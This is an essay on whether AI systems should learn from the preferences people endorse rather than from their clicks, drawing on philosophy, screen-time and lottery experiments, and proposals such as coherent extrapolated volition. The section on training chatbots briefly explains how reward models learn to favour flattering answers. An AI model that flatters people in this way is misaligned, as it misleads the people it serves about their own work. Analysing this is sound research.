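The bias is less of a problem when people judge themselves, although Strohminger and colleagues report that people see their own true selves as good, as they do other people's. If the woman with the phone says the real her would be asleep by midnight, she may only mean that she thinks sleep is better. On Watson's account, an observer should want to know this, because her values are what she judges to be good. Her statement could therefore be a good guide to her values, though it would be a poor guide to what she will do or how deeply she loves the videos.

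Strohminger and colleagues go further and conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. They argue that what people attribute to the true self depends on their own values, and that people believe in it regardless of the evidence, as when they call a thoroughly miserable and dishonest man good deep down. A true self of this kind could stay hidden for a whole lifetime, so no evidence would count against it.

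This is a good argument against the hidden and virtuous self that many people believe in, but it is much less effective against the philosophers' theories. Biased judgments about a thing don't show that it doesn't exist, just as disagreement between liberals and conservatives about the effects of taxes doesn't show that taxes have no effects. Bratman's policies and Jaworska's cares also appear in what a person plans, counts as a reason, worries about and grieves over, so they aren't hidden in the relevant sense. A claim that a man has a policy of putting his family first could turn out to be wrong.

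In an online discussion of the review, published as Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, commentators attributed the effect to reputation or to inflated opinions of oneself. Strohminger replied that people say the same about others. This rules out plain self-flattery, but participants could still be trying to make a good impression by thinking well of strangers. That motive is a less likely explanation for why people also see nations, rock bands and academic conferences as good in essence, since they have little to gain from judging a conference generously. This finding suggests that a general habit of thinking about essences produces at least part of the effect.

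The evidence that this belief is universal is mixed. People in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also tend to say that the true self is good. Another contributor to the journal club objected that some of the cross-cultural research shows only that people think of morality as central to the self, which is only indirect evidence about whether they distinguish a true self from the self at all. People who score above average for psychopathy don't treat morality as the most important part of someone's identity, which would make sense if people attribute to the true self whatever they prize.

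### Limits, ratings and clicks

Studies that compare endorsements with behaviour can support three separate claims. Endorsements may differ from choices, change less over time than choices do, or conflict less with one another. A designer has reason to collect endorsements only if they differ from clicks, but they could differ and still be just as changeable and contradictory.

There is good evidence that the preferences people endorse differ from the ones they act on. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a 2020 experiment on Americans' social media use in which some participants got a phone function that let them set their own daily time limit for each app. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), the study had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods, and people usually couldn't override a limit immediately after reaching it. Participants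 with the function used social media substantially less.

Setting a limit that shuts off one's own apps is stronger evidence of a real wish to cut down than a questionnaire answer, because it means losing access to the apps. Someone who only wanted to look disciplined could give the same answer on a questionnaire and lose nothing. The evidence is still imperfect, because participants knew the study was about screen time, and cutting down is a respectable thing to want.

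The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and concluded that self-control problems account for almost a third of social media use, or about forty minutes for someone who spends two hours a day on it. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they took people's longer-term preferences as the standard. Because their estimate attributes more than two thirds of use to other causes, a system that treated every late-night video as a lapse would be wrong most of the time.

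The experiment also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Someone who wrongly expects to stop at half past eleven without help will set no limit, or one that is too generous. The limits people choose may therefore understate how far their behaviour departs from what they want.

However, setting a limit doesn't show how someone feels about her own desires. The woman might set one only because she has to get up at seven, while her sister might set the same one because she is ashamed of craving videos. The experiment therefore shows that people choose differently in advance than in the moment, which is close to the claim about endorsement but not the same.

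*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, which relied mainly on engagement such as clicks, shares and likes. The audit compared the algorithm's selections with a newest-first timeline. The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them, so in this area, at least, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

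Users' stated preferences may be more reflective than their immediate reactions, as Milli and colleagues claimed, but rating a tweet can take a second, and the rating is still about the tweet. A man may say that he doesn't want to see an angry post without having any opinion about his tendency to stop and read such posts. By the standard of second-order endorsement, the audit compared a quick first-order reaction with a slightly slower one.

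Self-presentation is a serious worry here, because few people like to admit that they enjoy seeing their opponents abused. There is some evidence against it. Ranking tweets by stated preference reduced anger and hostility in the timeline, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers by showing people less from the other side. Someone answering to impress a researcher would probably claim to welcome opposing views. However, two members of the team, writing for CloudResearch, cautioned that each user had rated only twenty tweets, ten of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so the pool may not have included civil tweets from the other side.

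A newer study compared the feed on the platform, now called X, with users' values in general. According to a Stanford report (2026), researchers found a basic mismatch between what the "For You" feed showed people and the personal values they stated, and the feed drifted further from those values as the algorithm got better at reading people's behaviour. The paper's title, which 404 Media (2026) gives in full, calls the mismatch "a reflection of value tensions in engagement", so the researchers seem to attribute it to engagement itself rather than to errors in measuring engagement.

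The stated values in this study are closer than a rating of one tweet to Watson's idea of principles a person would set out in a cool moment. They are also easier to embellish, because almost anyone will say that she values kindness and honesty, and saying so requires nothing of her. A feed that doesn't match such a list may fail to reflect what she values, or it may reflect values she would rather not mention. The comparison alone can't show which explanation is right, but together with the phone-limit experiment it makes the first more likely, because people in that experiment also restricted themselves.

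### Whether endorsements last

The phone experiment gives some indirect evidence about stability. Another group of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over one three-week period, and they were still using it less after the payments ended. The researchers took this as a sign that social media is habit-forming, and found that people don't take this into account enough when they decide how much to use it.

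A record of someone's clicks in June partly reflects what happened to her in April, and a fairly small payment can change it, so clicks are a less stable guide than the amount of data might suggest. To show that endorsements are more stable, researchers would have to ask people repeatedly for their ideal amount of screen time and find that the answers changed less than their behaviour. Ideals might change too. After cutting down for three weeks, a person may think that even her new level is too high, or she may decide that she had been worrying about nothing.

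Limits and payments did bring behaviour closer to people's ideals. Technology Decisions reports that the gap between stated ideal and actual screen time narrowed, and that participants said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them to procrastinate. Participants became more unified in the sense that their behaviour agreed better with what they endorsed, but their endorsements could still have contradicted one another.

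The best-known evidence that endorsed aims last comes from research on personal goals. In *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being*, Sheldon and Elliot (1999) studied self-concordant goals, which fit a person's developing interests and core values. They followed several groups of American students, including 169 who answered questionnaires five times over three months and 73 who answered them eleven times. Students with self-concordant goals put more sustained effort into them and were more likely to attain them. Those who attained such goals also gained more in well-being than those who attained other goals.

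Two students may both be trying to get a first-class degree, one because she loves the subject and the other because her parents will pay her fees only if she does. The model places such reasons on a scale, with values, interests and enjoyment at one end and rewards and pressure at the other (Sezer, Riddell and colleagues, 2024). Sezer and colleagues tested the model again and found support for its main claim, with correlations above 0.4 among the variables it links. Psychologists consider that very large, though a correlation of 0.4 means that one variable accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other. Sheldon co-wrote the paper, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

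These studies show that people persist longer with goals they identify with. A value learner needs to know whether people keep identifying with the same goals, which the studies don't show. Sheldon and Elliot compared some goals with others, so they didn't test whether people's endorsements differ from their choices, though the scale assumes that people often pursue goals for reasons that aren't their own. They also didn't test whether the goals a person identifies with fit together. A student could be devoted to both medicine and the violin, work hard at each, and not have enough time for both.

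The scale also groups enjoyment with values, although Watson spent much of *Free Agency* separating wanting from valuing. If the woman's brother made a goal of his late nights, it would probably count as self-concordant because he loves them, even though he thinks an early bedtime would be better. This fits Jaworska's idea of caring, or Watson's later view, better than endorsement. So the findings may show that enjoyment keeps people going and that approval adds little. Because students reported their own happiness, those who wanted to seem purposeful may have said both that their goals were their own and that they were doing well.

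### Rules that people accept and break

The clearest test of coherence uses lotteries. Economists have long known that people break some axioms, or basic rules, of rational choice. Suppose someone chooses £20 for certain over an 80% chance of £30, then chooses a 20% chance of £30 over a 25% chance of £20. Both choices seem sensible, and many people make them. But the second pair of options is the first pair preceded by a 75% risk of getting nothing, and under one standard axiom, a risk common to both options shouldn't change which one she prefers.

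Let *u* stand for how much a sum is worth to her, with *u*(0) = 0. Her first choice means that *u*(20) > 0.8 × *u*(30). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × *u*(20) > 0.2 × *u*(30), so she should take the 25% chance of £20. She took the 20% chance of £30 instead, which contradicts her first choice.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people often kept to choices that broke a rule of rational choice even after reading an argument for the rule. Many researchers concluded that these choices were not mistakes but showed what people really prefer. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants judge for themselves. Participants first reported which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments designed to encourage sincere answers. They then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke axioms they had accepted. Finally,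 they saw the conflicts and could reconsider.

Many participants revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms. An earlier version of the paper, a 2019 working paper by Nielsen and Rehbeck, made the stronger claim that a majority wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to match. In a shorter online experiment, these mistakes were related to response times and measures of cognition, as one might expect if some of them were slips.

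Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring second-order preferences directly. Participants said what they wanted their preferences to be like, much as Sen imagined someone ranking her own orderings, and they could see that their choices differed from what they endorsed. The design also bears on the authority problem, because the researchers didn't have to assume that the higher-level attitude should take priority. Participants could have withdrawn their support for the rule and kept the lottery choice, so when they changed the choice, they were treating the rule as the better guide.

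But the revisions may partly reflect another kind of self-presentation. An experimenter who points out that someone has contradicted herself more or less invites her to fix it, and people like to appear consistent. Paying for sincere answers can't fully remove this pressure. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that existing methods, including this one, involve some "education" or "preaching", and that some people may regard their own violations as rational and keep them on purpose.

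A woman may reasonably want to avoid the regret of giving up a certain £20 and winning nothing. In the second pair of lotteries she would probably have won nothing anyway, so she has less to regret. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* uses a similar procedure to separate true preferences, such as regret avoidance, from errors, such as misjudging the odds. It counts people as mistaken if they revise their lottery choices to comply with an axiom they had broken.

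People may also accept some axioms more firmly than others, which an average over all of them would hide. A team including the political scientist Simon Varaine has therefore reproduced the original analysis and replicated the study, focusing on how the results differ between axioms. For example, someone might always correct a circular ranking but still defend her attitude to guaranteed prizes. She would then endorse consistency only in part, and a system that imposed every axiom on her in the name of her own values would overrule her.

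Nielsen and Rehbeck's results give only limited support to the claim that endorsed preferences are coherent. The axioms are rules of consistency, so people who revise their choices to fit them necessarily become more consistent. The experiment shows that many people want this, but not that their other endorsements, about work, family or sleep, agree with one another. It was also limited to a single task about money that involved no cravings. Fixing a contradiction in the laboratory doesn't show whether participants would make the revised choices again a month later.

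An axiom also doesn't determine which choice to give up. The woman with the lotteries could become consistent by taking the 80% chance of £30 in the first pair or the 25% chance of £20 in the second. Similarly, if she approves of her late nights on Saturday, condemns them on Monday and wants her views to be consistent, she could become more forgiving on Mondays or stricter on Saturdays. Even knowing that she wanted consistency, someone trying to learn her values would have to find out which choice or view she would keep.

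## Proposals that AI should learn what people endorse, 2004–2022

A system that learns only from people's behaviour can't ask them which choices they regard as mistakes, as Nielsen and Rehbeck could with their participants' lottery choices. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what counts as a mistake. Since 2004, a few AI researchers have proposed basing that decision on people's wishes about their own desires.

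*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) explains why the designers can't leave the decision to the system. To revise its goal, a system needs a standard for judging the new goal better, and that standard is then its real goal. Petersen uses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine has the fixed goal of realising the values someone has written down and put in an envelope. The machine can keep learning about the contents without changing its goal. Someone building a system to help the woman with the phone has to decide whether the envelope contains what she chooses, what she endorses, or something else.

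### Seven nights in ten

Many researchers use inverse reinforcement learning for value learning, which means inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. The method produces a reward function that gives a score to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens to this method when nobody knows how rational the person is.

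They described a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and biases. Her policy *π* is what she does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. An observer sees only *π* and has to infer both *p* and *R*.

Suppose the woman watches videos past midnight on seven nights in ten, in no particular pattern. At least four explanations fit:

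| How she chooses (planner) | What things are worth to her (reward function) | Nights she watches |
|---|---|---|
| She does whatever is worth more to her that night | Videos are worth more than sleep on seven nights in ten | 7 in 10 |
| She does whatever is worth more, except when a craving takes over, which happens on seven nights in ten | Sleep is always worth more than videos | 7 in 10 |
| She follows a habit, whatever things are worth | Nothing is worth anything | 7 in 10 |
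| She does whatever is worth less to her that night | Sleep is worth more than videos on seven nights in ten | 7 in 10 |

The disagreement is about the first two rows. Under both, any particular record of seven late nights and three early ones has a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.002. An observer who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely will therefore still think so after ten nights or ten thousand.

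Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the policy. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing her in other situations doesn't help. The time limit she set on Sunday and her complaints to her sister are also behaviour, and they express what she values under one planner but are a habit of trying to sound sensible under another.

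Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a recent example, in which a machine can't recover a person's exact utility function but recovers one that yields the same preferences. Scoring sleep and videos at 10 and 5 represents the same preference for the woman as scoring them at 20 and 10. The ambiguity in the table is worse because it leaves unclear which of the two she prefers.

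Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The habit explanation needs almost nothing more, since it copies her behaviour into the planner and sets every reward to zero. Another very short explanation is that she is perfectly rational and gets one point for doing whatever she does. A reasonable explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong her craving is and how badly she misjudges the next morning. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour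 unchanged and adds very little to the program.

The two researchers gave examples, but no proof, to support their conjecture that reasonable explanations are longer. One example is the finding that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Nobody has a short formula for such details, so the conjecture is plausible.

To infer what someone wants, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann called a normative assumption. This is a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as good reasoning, and it can't come from observation. People rely on such assumptions whenever they discount what a drunk friend says he wants.

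One option is to use endorsement. The designer could assume that a desire reflects a person's reward function if she approves of it on reflection, and a fault in her planner if she disapproves. The woman's wish to be free of the craving would then favour the second row of the table. But Armstrong and Mindermann warned against simply adopting people's own assessments of their rationality, which vary with culture, the order of the questions and the arguments people have just heard. People also tend to overlook their own biases. These problems don't rule out endorsement, since clicks also vary with the order in which videos appear, but a designer who relies on it still has to specify when and how to ask her.

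### The wishes of a better-informed self

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a much more ambitious use of endorsement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its programmers didn't trust their own moral opinions. He began with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

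Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and then to act where those wishes agreed. The third condition is the first to involve second-order wishes. In his example, Fred wants a diamond but picks the wrong box. Learning where the diamond is would change only Fred's information, while becoming more the person he wishes he were would change his desires.

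In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims he is doing it to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI works out what Fred would think if he had less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by the killing. Yudkowsky concluded that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

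The AI also uses second-order wishes to decide which desires to extrapolate from. Before it works out what Fred's volition favours, it checks whether Fred would want a particular desire to count towards that volition. The two steps could have different results for the woman with the phone. Leaving out her craving removes one consideration and leaves the rest of her as she is, while imagining her as someone who gets bored at midnight could also change what she wants from her evenings and her friends. Frankfurt's second-order volitions choose between desires a person already has, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal, like Lewis's ideal conditions, relies on judgments the person has never made.

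Yudkowsky named three ways such judgments can be unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person hasn't decided what sort of person to become and many other choices depend on it. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, and the woman who approves of her late nights on Saturday and condemns them on Monday is a mild case. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and it ranges from wishes she would readily agree with to ones she would find incomprehensible.

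Yudkowsky thought people's distant wishes should count more as reasons to prevent things than as reasons to do them. If people's far-future selves would probably care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, that is a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. He was stricter about human helpers, who he thought should not go beyond what the friend they are helping would readily agree to. If the woman has heard her sister's arguments about sleep and still disagrees, on his view the sister has to accept it.

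Yudkowsky wrote that the essay was obsolete within two days. He had come to see the procedure only as a way to ask people what procedure they would want instead. He also accepted that different reasonable starting procedures might settle on different results, each best by its own standard. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, restated the idea as an alternative to programming a moral theory into a machine.

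The proposal describes a target but doesn't explain how to reach it. It has one advantage over learning from clicks, which is that the AI Yudkowsky imagined can inspect Fred's mind as well as his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann later considered a similar case, in which Alice holds a strong poker hand and Bob bets as though his is stronger. She calls, either because she wants his money and thinks the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks his confidence means he has the better hand. Someone who could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which motive she had, but would still have to assume that the parts of her reasoning mean what they seem to mean. An AI inspecting Fred's mind would also have to assume that his hope of hating nobody is a sincere wish and not just something he likes to repeat.

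### Overriding a preference or weighing it

By 2016 Armstrong had made a more limited proposal in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. The system would start from the preferences that a person's choices reveal and correct them with a bias term. The person's higher-order preferences alone would determine the correction, so something would count as a bias only if she endorsed calling it one. If she thinks it is fine to eat more when she is sad, doing so isn't a bias, even if an economist would call it one.

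Armstrong distinguished influences that people would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry, from standards they would like their decisions to meet, such as consistency over time. He also gave a reason for considering preferences above the second order. A diner chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid this and would accept the rule that an option they don't choose shouldn't affect their choice among the others. But a polite guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle one, and would take the smallest if the largest weren't there. He breaks the same rule but sees nothing wrong with doing so. In Armstrong's terms, he has a third-order preference that supports his choice against his second-order rule.

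As a working assumption, Armstrong let higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones. He considered weighing them against one another, since a wish to stop procrastinating is good only if it doesn't make someone lose too much imagination, but he was unsure how the weights would work. He also avoided the regress problem by stipulating a stop at the fourth order.

The two rules can give quite different results. Suppose a system is choosing how much video to offer the woman after midnight, and it has these invented scores:

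| Videos after midnight | Value suggested by her clicks | Her approval on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Half an hour | 6 | 8 |
| Two hours | 10 | 0 |

If approval overrides clicks, the target is no videos. A weighted rule gives approval a weight *w* and clicks a weight 1 − *w*, so no videos scores 10*w*, half an hour scores 6 + 2*w*, and two hours scores 10 − 10*w*. With equal weights the scores are 5, 7 and 5, so the target is half an hour. It stays there for any *w* between a third and three quarters. Above that range the target is no videos, and below it the target is two hours.

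The override rule can also be unstable. Suppose the woman reads a book about perfectionism and begins to wish faintly that she disapproved of herself less. This wish is third-order, so it overrides her disapproval. The system can then use only her clicks, and the target jumps from no videos to two hours. Under the weighted rule, the same faint wish might lower *w* from 0.5 to 0.4. The scores become 4, 6.8 and 6, and the target stays at half an hour.

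The weighted rule needs a common scale for clicks and approval. If the designer had scored the clicks out of 20 and kept *w* at 0.4, the options would score 4, 10.4 and 12, and the target would be two hours. Nothing in the woman's behaviour shows which scale is right. The override rule needs only the order of the options. The designer could ask her how much weight her approval should have, but her answer would be another higher-order preference, which the designer would also have to weight.

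Neither rule seems right for everyone. A manager who notices that he marks down applicants with foreign accents may want the accent to count for nothing, and a system that gave it even a small weight would misrepresent him. The woman sees some value in the videos and only wants them to count for less. So a second-order wish can itself specify whether to discard a desire or reduce its weight, much as Bratman's policies do. Armstrong later came to prefer keeping an overruled preference at a very low weight, because he could not tell where a habit of discarding preferences might lead.

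### How people want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner, another AI researcher, proposed applying second-order preferences to the learning process. For example, a smoker's behaviour may be easiest to predict by supposing that he wants cigarettes, but he may prefer that anyone modelling him treat the cigarettes as an addiction rather than something he truly wants.

Steiner's sketch starts with a huge number of predictive models of the world, each including a claim about what the person values. The system ranks them using rules such as accuracy and simplicity, and some examples that people have labelled as good. It then looks in the best models for preferences about the modelling process, adjusts the rules slightly to respect them, and repeats the process. In the smoker's case, the first round might find that he wants cigarettes and wants others to see this as an addiction. The next round would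 rank models that treat it as an addiction slightly higher. Steiner acknowledged that the sketch assumes unlimited computing power and leaves several steps unsolved.

The result depends heavily on the first round. If the starting rules treat the smoker's complaints about smoking as noise, the system won't find the wish that was supposed to correct it. People may also want to be modeled in flattering ways. For example, a man who drinks a bottle of wine every evening may sincerely prefer to be seen as a connoisseur.

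Armstrong hoped to draw the starting rules from the way people already interpret one another, because people largely agree about when someone is angry or too drunk to judge well. He thought a system could extract these shared assumptions from people and then use them to learn anyone's values.

A critic replied that this is no easier than the original problem. An observer must also infer, from what a person does and says, how that person infers other people's preferences, so the result about planners and reward functions applies here too. The critic added that people can misjudge one another. If a woman thinks her neighbour wants company, but would realise on reflection that he wants to be left alone, a system that copies her present judgment will learn the wrong thing about him.

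Armstrong conceded that the two problems are equally hard but thought neuroscience might make both solvable by showing how people represent better and worse outcomes in their minds. The critic doubted that anyone could do this soon, and pointed out that when a person thinks about her neighbour, her mind represents his wishes as well as her own, so a neuroscientist would need a way to tell them apart.

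The objection is right that looking at how people interpret one another still requires an assumption. That assumption could be better than one programmer's opinion, because most people share it. But people also share biases, and the experiments on the true self suggest that extracting their methods of interpretation would also extract their tendency to see whatever they approve of as what someone really wants.

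### Idealized selves that disagree

These proposals work best if a person's wishes about herself lead to a definite result. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned whether they do. He examined the view that something is valuable for a person if she would value it after an idealizing process, such as learning all the relevant facts and reflecting on them.

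He imagined a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her too. If the idealizing process includes reading the novel, her ideal self is an egoist who will say that the book opened her eyes. Otherwise, her ideal self is an altruist who will say that she avoided brainwashing. Including every book and experience might not help, because their order could also affect what people end up valuing.

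Carlsmith doubted that full information would settle such questions, because a being that knew everything would be very unlike the person it started from. He imagined a version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, that wants to fill the world with patterns of light it can't explain to him. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He saw no obvious way to tell whether it had discovered something precious or gone mad.

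A person could choose the idealizing process by her own standards, as Yudkowsky's phrase about being more the people we wished we were suggests. Carlsmith replied that she may be as divided about those standards as about anything else. He also asked why they should prevail over her other attitudes: "What grants meta-ness such pride of place?" This is the authority problem again, and Armstrong's rule of precedence assumes an answer to it. The person could instead use whatever process her idealized self would approve of, but that test is too easy to pass. If a captor brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would then approve of the brainwashing because it led her to care about paperclips.

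Carlsmith also considered the reply, in defense of idealization, that a person's possible selves may differ on many things and still agree on some. For example, hardly any of Carlsmith's possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. This partial agreement may be enough to make them worth listening to.

The reply is correct, but it does little to show that endorsement is a more unified target than behaviour, because the woman's clicks and purchases also show that she doesn't want to eat bricks. To show that, her endorsements would have to agree where her reactions conflict. Suppose she watches late every Saturday and on about two weeknights in three. Of ten well-informed versions of her, nine would keep weeknights for sleep, but they would split five to five on whether to give up the late Saturdays. Her endorsements would then be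 more unified than her behaviour about weeknights and less unified about Saturdays.

Carlsmith's argument shows that reflection need not lead each person to a single set of values. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that people's endorsements agree with one another more than their reactions do, because he didn't argue that reactions agree any better. Researchers could test the weaker claim for extrapolations over what Yudkowsky called a short distance by explaining the relevant facts to people in different orders and seeing how often their conclusions matched. Nobody has evidence about the distant selves that Yudkowsky also had in mind, and Carlsmith's examples give good reason not to assume that they would agree.

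Carlsmith concluded that people partly create their values by choosing, and that they may reject an ideal self even if every process produced the same one. If so, part of the letter in Bostrom's envelope is still unwritten, and a system that completed it would be making the woman's choice for her. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this, since he wanted the AI to leave options open where people had not yet decided.

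### Later work on learning from choices

Researchers have since become more careful about what they infer from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests treating preferences as comparisons based on more basic judgments, such as how helpful or beautiful something is. It also points out that putting all of a person's values in one utility function assumes that she can always trade them off against one another. Gunnarsson's Donnie Brasco, who values two lives and can't rank them, would be a counterexample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences, not the rewards that helped produce them, and that the method confuses reward with value in human psychology. The second criticism relies on a distinction close to Watson's between wanting and valuing.

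Some methods still assume that people choose rationally given their values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that first learns how well each option serves each of several values, which it could do from questionnaires. It then infers from a person's choices how much weight she gives each value. If *x* and *y* measure how well an option serves fun and rest, for example, it might conclude that she ranks options by 2*x* + *y*. Because the weights come from behaviour alone, a woman who watches past midnight on seven nights in ten will seem to care more about fun than rest, whether or not she wishes she had gone to bed.

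## Systems built to elicit endorsed values, 2023–2026

A person's viewing history can't reveal a wish they have never acted on, so several researchers have tried asking people about their values and building the answers into AI systems. Chatbot developers already ask people for judgments during training, but usually quick ones.

### Choosing between two answers

A large language model, the type of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict how a piece of text will continue. This doesn't make its answers helpful or safe, so developers then train it on people's comparisons. Typically the model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to give high scores to the kinds of answer raters pick. They then adjust the chatbot until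 its answers score well. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, uses the same type of data without a reward model.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the usual assumption is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is what the option is worth to the person and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose a man shows a chatbot a short story he has written and gets two answers, one that praises it and one that says the ending doesn't work. If *β* is 1 and he picks the praise 73% of the time, the formula implies that praise is worth one unit more to him. If he picks it 95% of the time, the gap is nearly three units. The formula allows only for random mistakes, so the more reliably he gives in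 to flattery, the more he seems to value it, even though he may wish he could take criticism.

Most research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, works with people's choices. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 well-cited alignment papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% neither defined nor described values. The 82% is probably too high, because the team started with four famous papers, at least three of them about training on human feedback, and collected others that cited them. The 79% is also rough, since pairs of annotators agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values.

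Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that "preference" is too thin a concept to capture what a person values. Saying that the man prefers praise may mean that he tends to choose it, enjoys it more, or judges it better all things considered, and a record of his choices doesn't show which. Watson separated wanting from valuing to preserve these differences.

A preference also doesn't show why a person holds it. If the man does pick the criticism, he may want to become a better writer, or he may only have found the praise badly phrased. Only the first reason suggests that he would probably also want frank comments on a job application. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the results against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The man might judge one answer more encouraging and the other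 more honest, but have no settled view about how to weigh encouragement against honesty.

In reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a person's goals can't be separated from her mistakes using behaviour alone, they propose assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. A system could then expect certain mistakes and give more weight to decisions a person took longer over. This assumption is reasonable for someone filling in a tax return, but less reliable for the woman at half past one, who may spend twenty minutes persuading herself that she doesn't need much sleep.

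### Reflection before the reward

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to improve on quick comparisons by having people talk through their judgments with a language model. In their main study, 21 participants from the University of Waterloo had to teach the system what they counted as respectful behaviour. They watched a blue agent move around a small grid that contained apples, garbage and three other agents. Each of the four agents owned an orchard.

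The system grouped similar recordings of the agent and showed the participant a typical example from each group. She said whether the agent had been respectful and why. The language model then guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might also care about. If she had complained only about trespassing, it might suggest clearing up garbage. She replied, and could revise her earlier answers if she had changed her mind.

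The system next looked for the recording it was least sure about. If the language model gave one recording a 55% chance of being respectful by her standards and a 45% chance of not being, its uncertainty was 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.9. For a recording it rated at 95% and 5%, the uncertainty was 0.1, so the system asked her about the first. The finished reward model was the language model itself, which used the whole conversation to label new recordings as respectful or not, keeping her values in her own words instead of converting them into weights.

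After the conversation, which took about sixteen minutes, each participant labelled fifty recordings. Blair and colleagues used some of the labelled recordings to compare the system with a version without the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on up to thirty labels from each person. Nine other participants did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

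| Share of a participant's labels predicted correctly | Respect (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on that person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect weight the two possible labels equally, so guessing would score about 50%. The dialogue helped in both studies, but because the second had nine participants, its gain could be as small as four percentage points. The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on the same set, so a network trained on everyone's labels learned nothing useful about any of them. People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, where networks trained on thirty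 labels alone did better than the language model with a conversation and about six examples.

The participants gave all their test labels after the conversation. The dialogue may have brought out what they already thought, or it may have changed their views. The system had suggested features to them, and in interviews five of the 21 described revising their idea of respect in response. If someone starts to care about garbage because the system mentioned it, the system will predict her labels better without having learned anything about what she valued an hour earlier. The system may also have done better just because participants had told it more. Asking them to label the same recordings before and after the conversation would help separate these explanations.

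The participants also had no desire to resist, since none of them wanted disrespect from the blue square. The study compared more and less considered judgments about someone else's conduct, which resembles Watson's cool moment, but participants weren't asked which of their own desires they approved of.

### What people pay attention to

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system needs some idea of what counts as an answer, as well as better questions. Preferences don't supply that idea, according to the paper, because a preference looks the same whether it comes from a value, an addiction or social pressure. It also argues that counting only informed preferences, or people's preferences about their preferences, still depends on an outside judgment about which ones are authentic.

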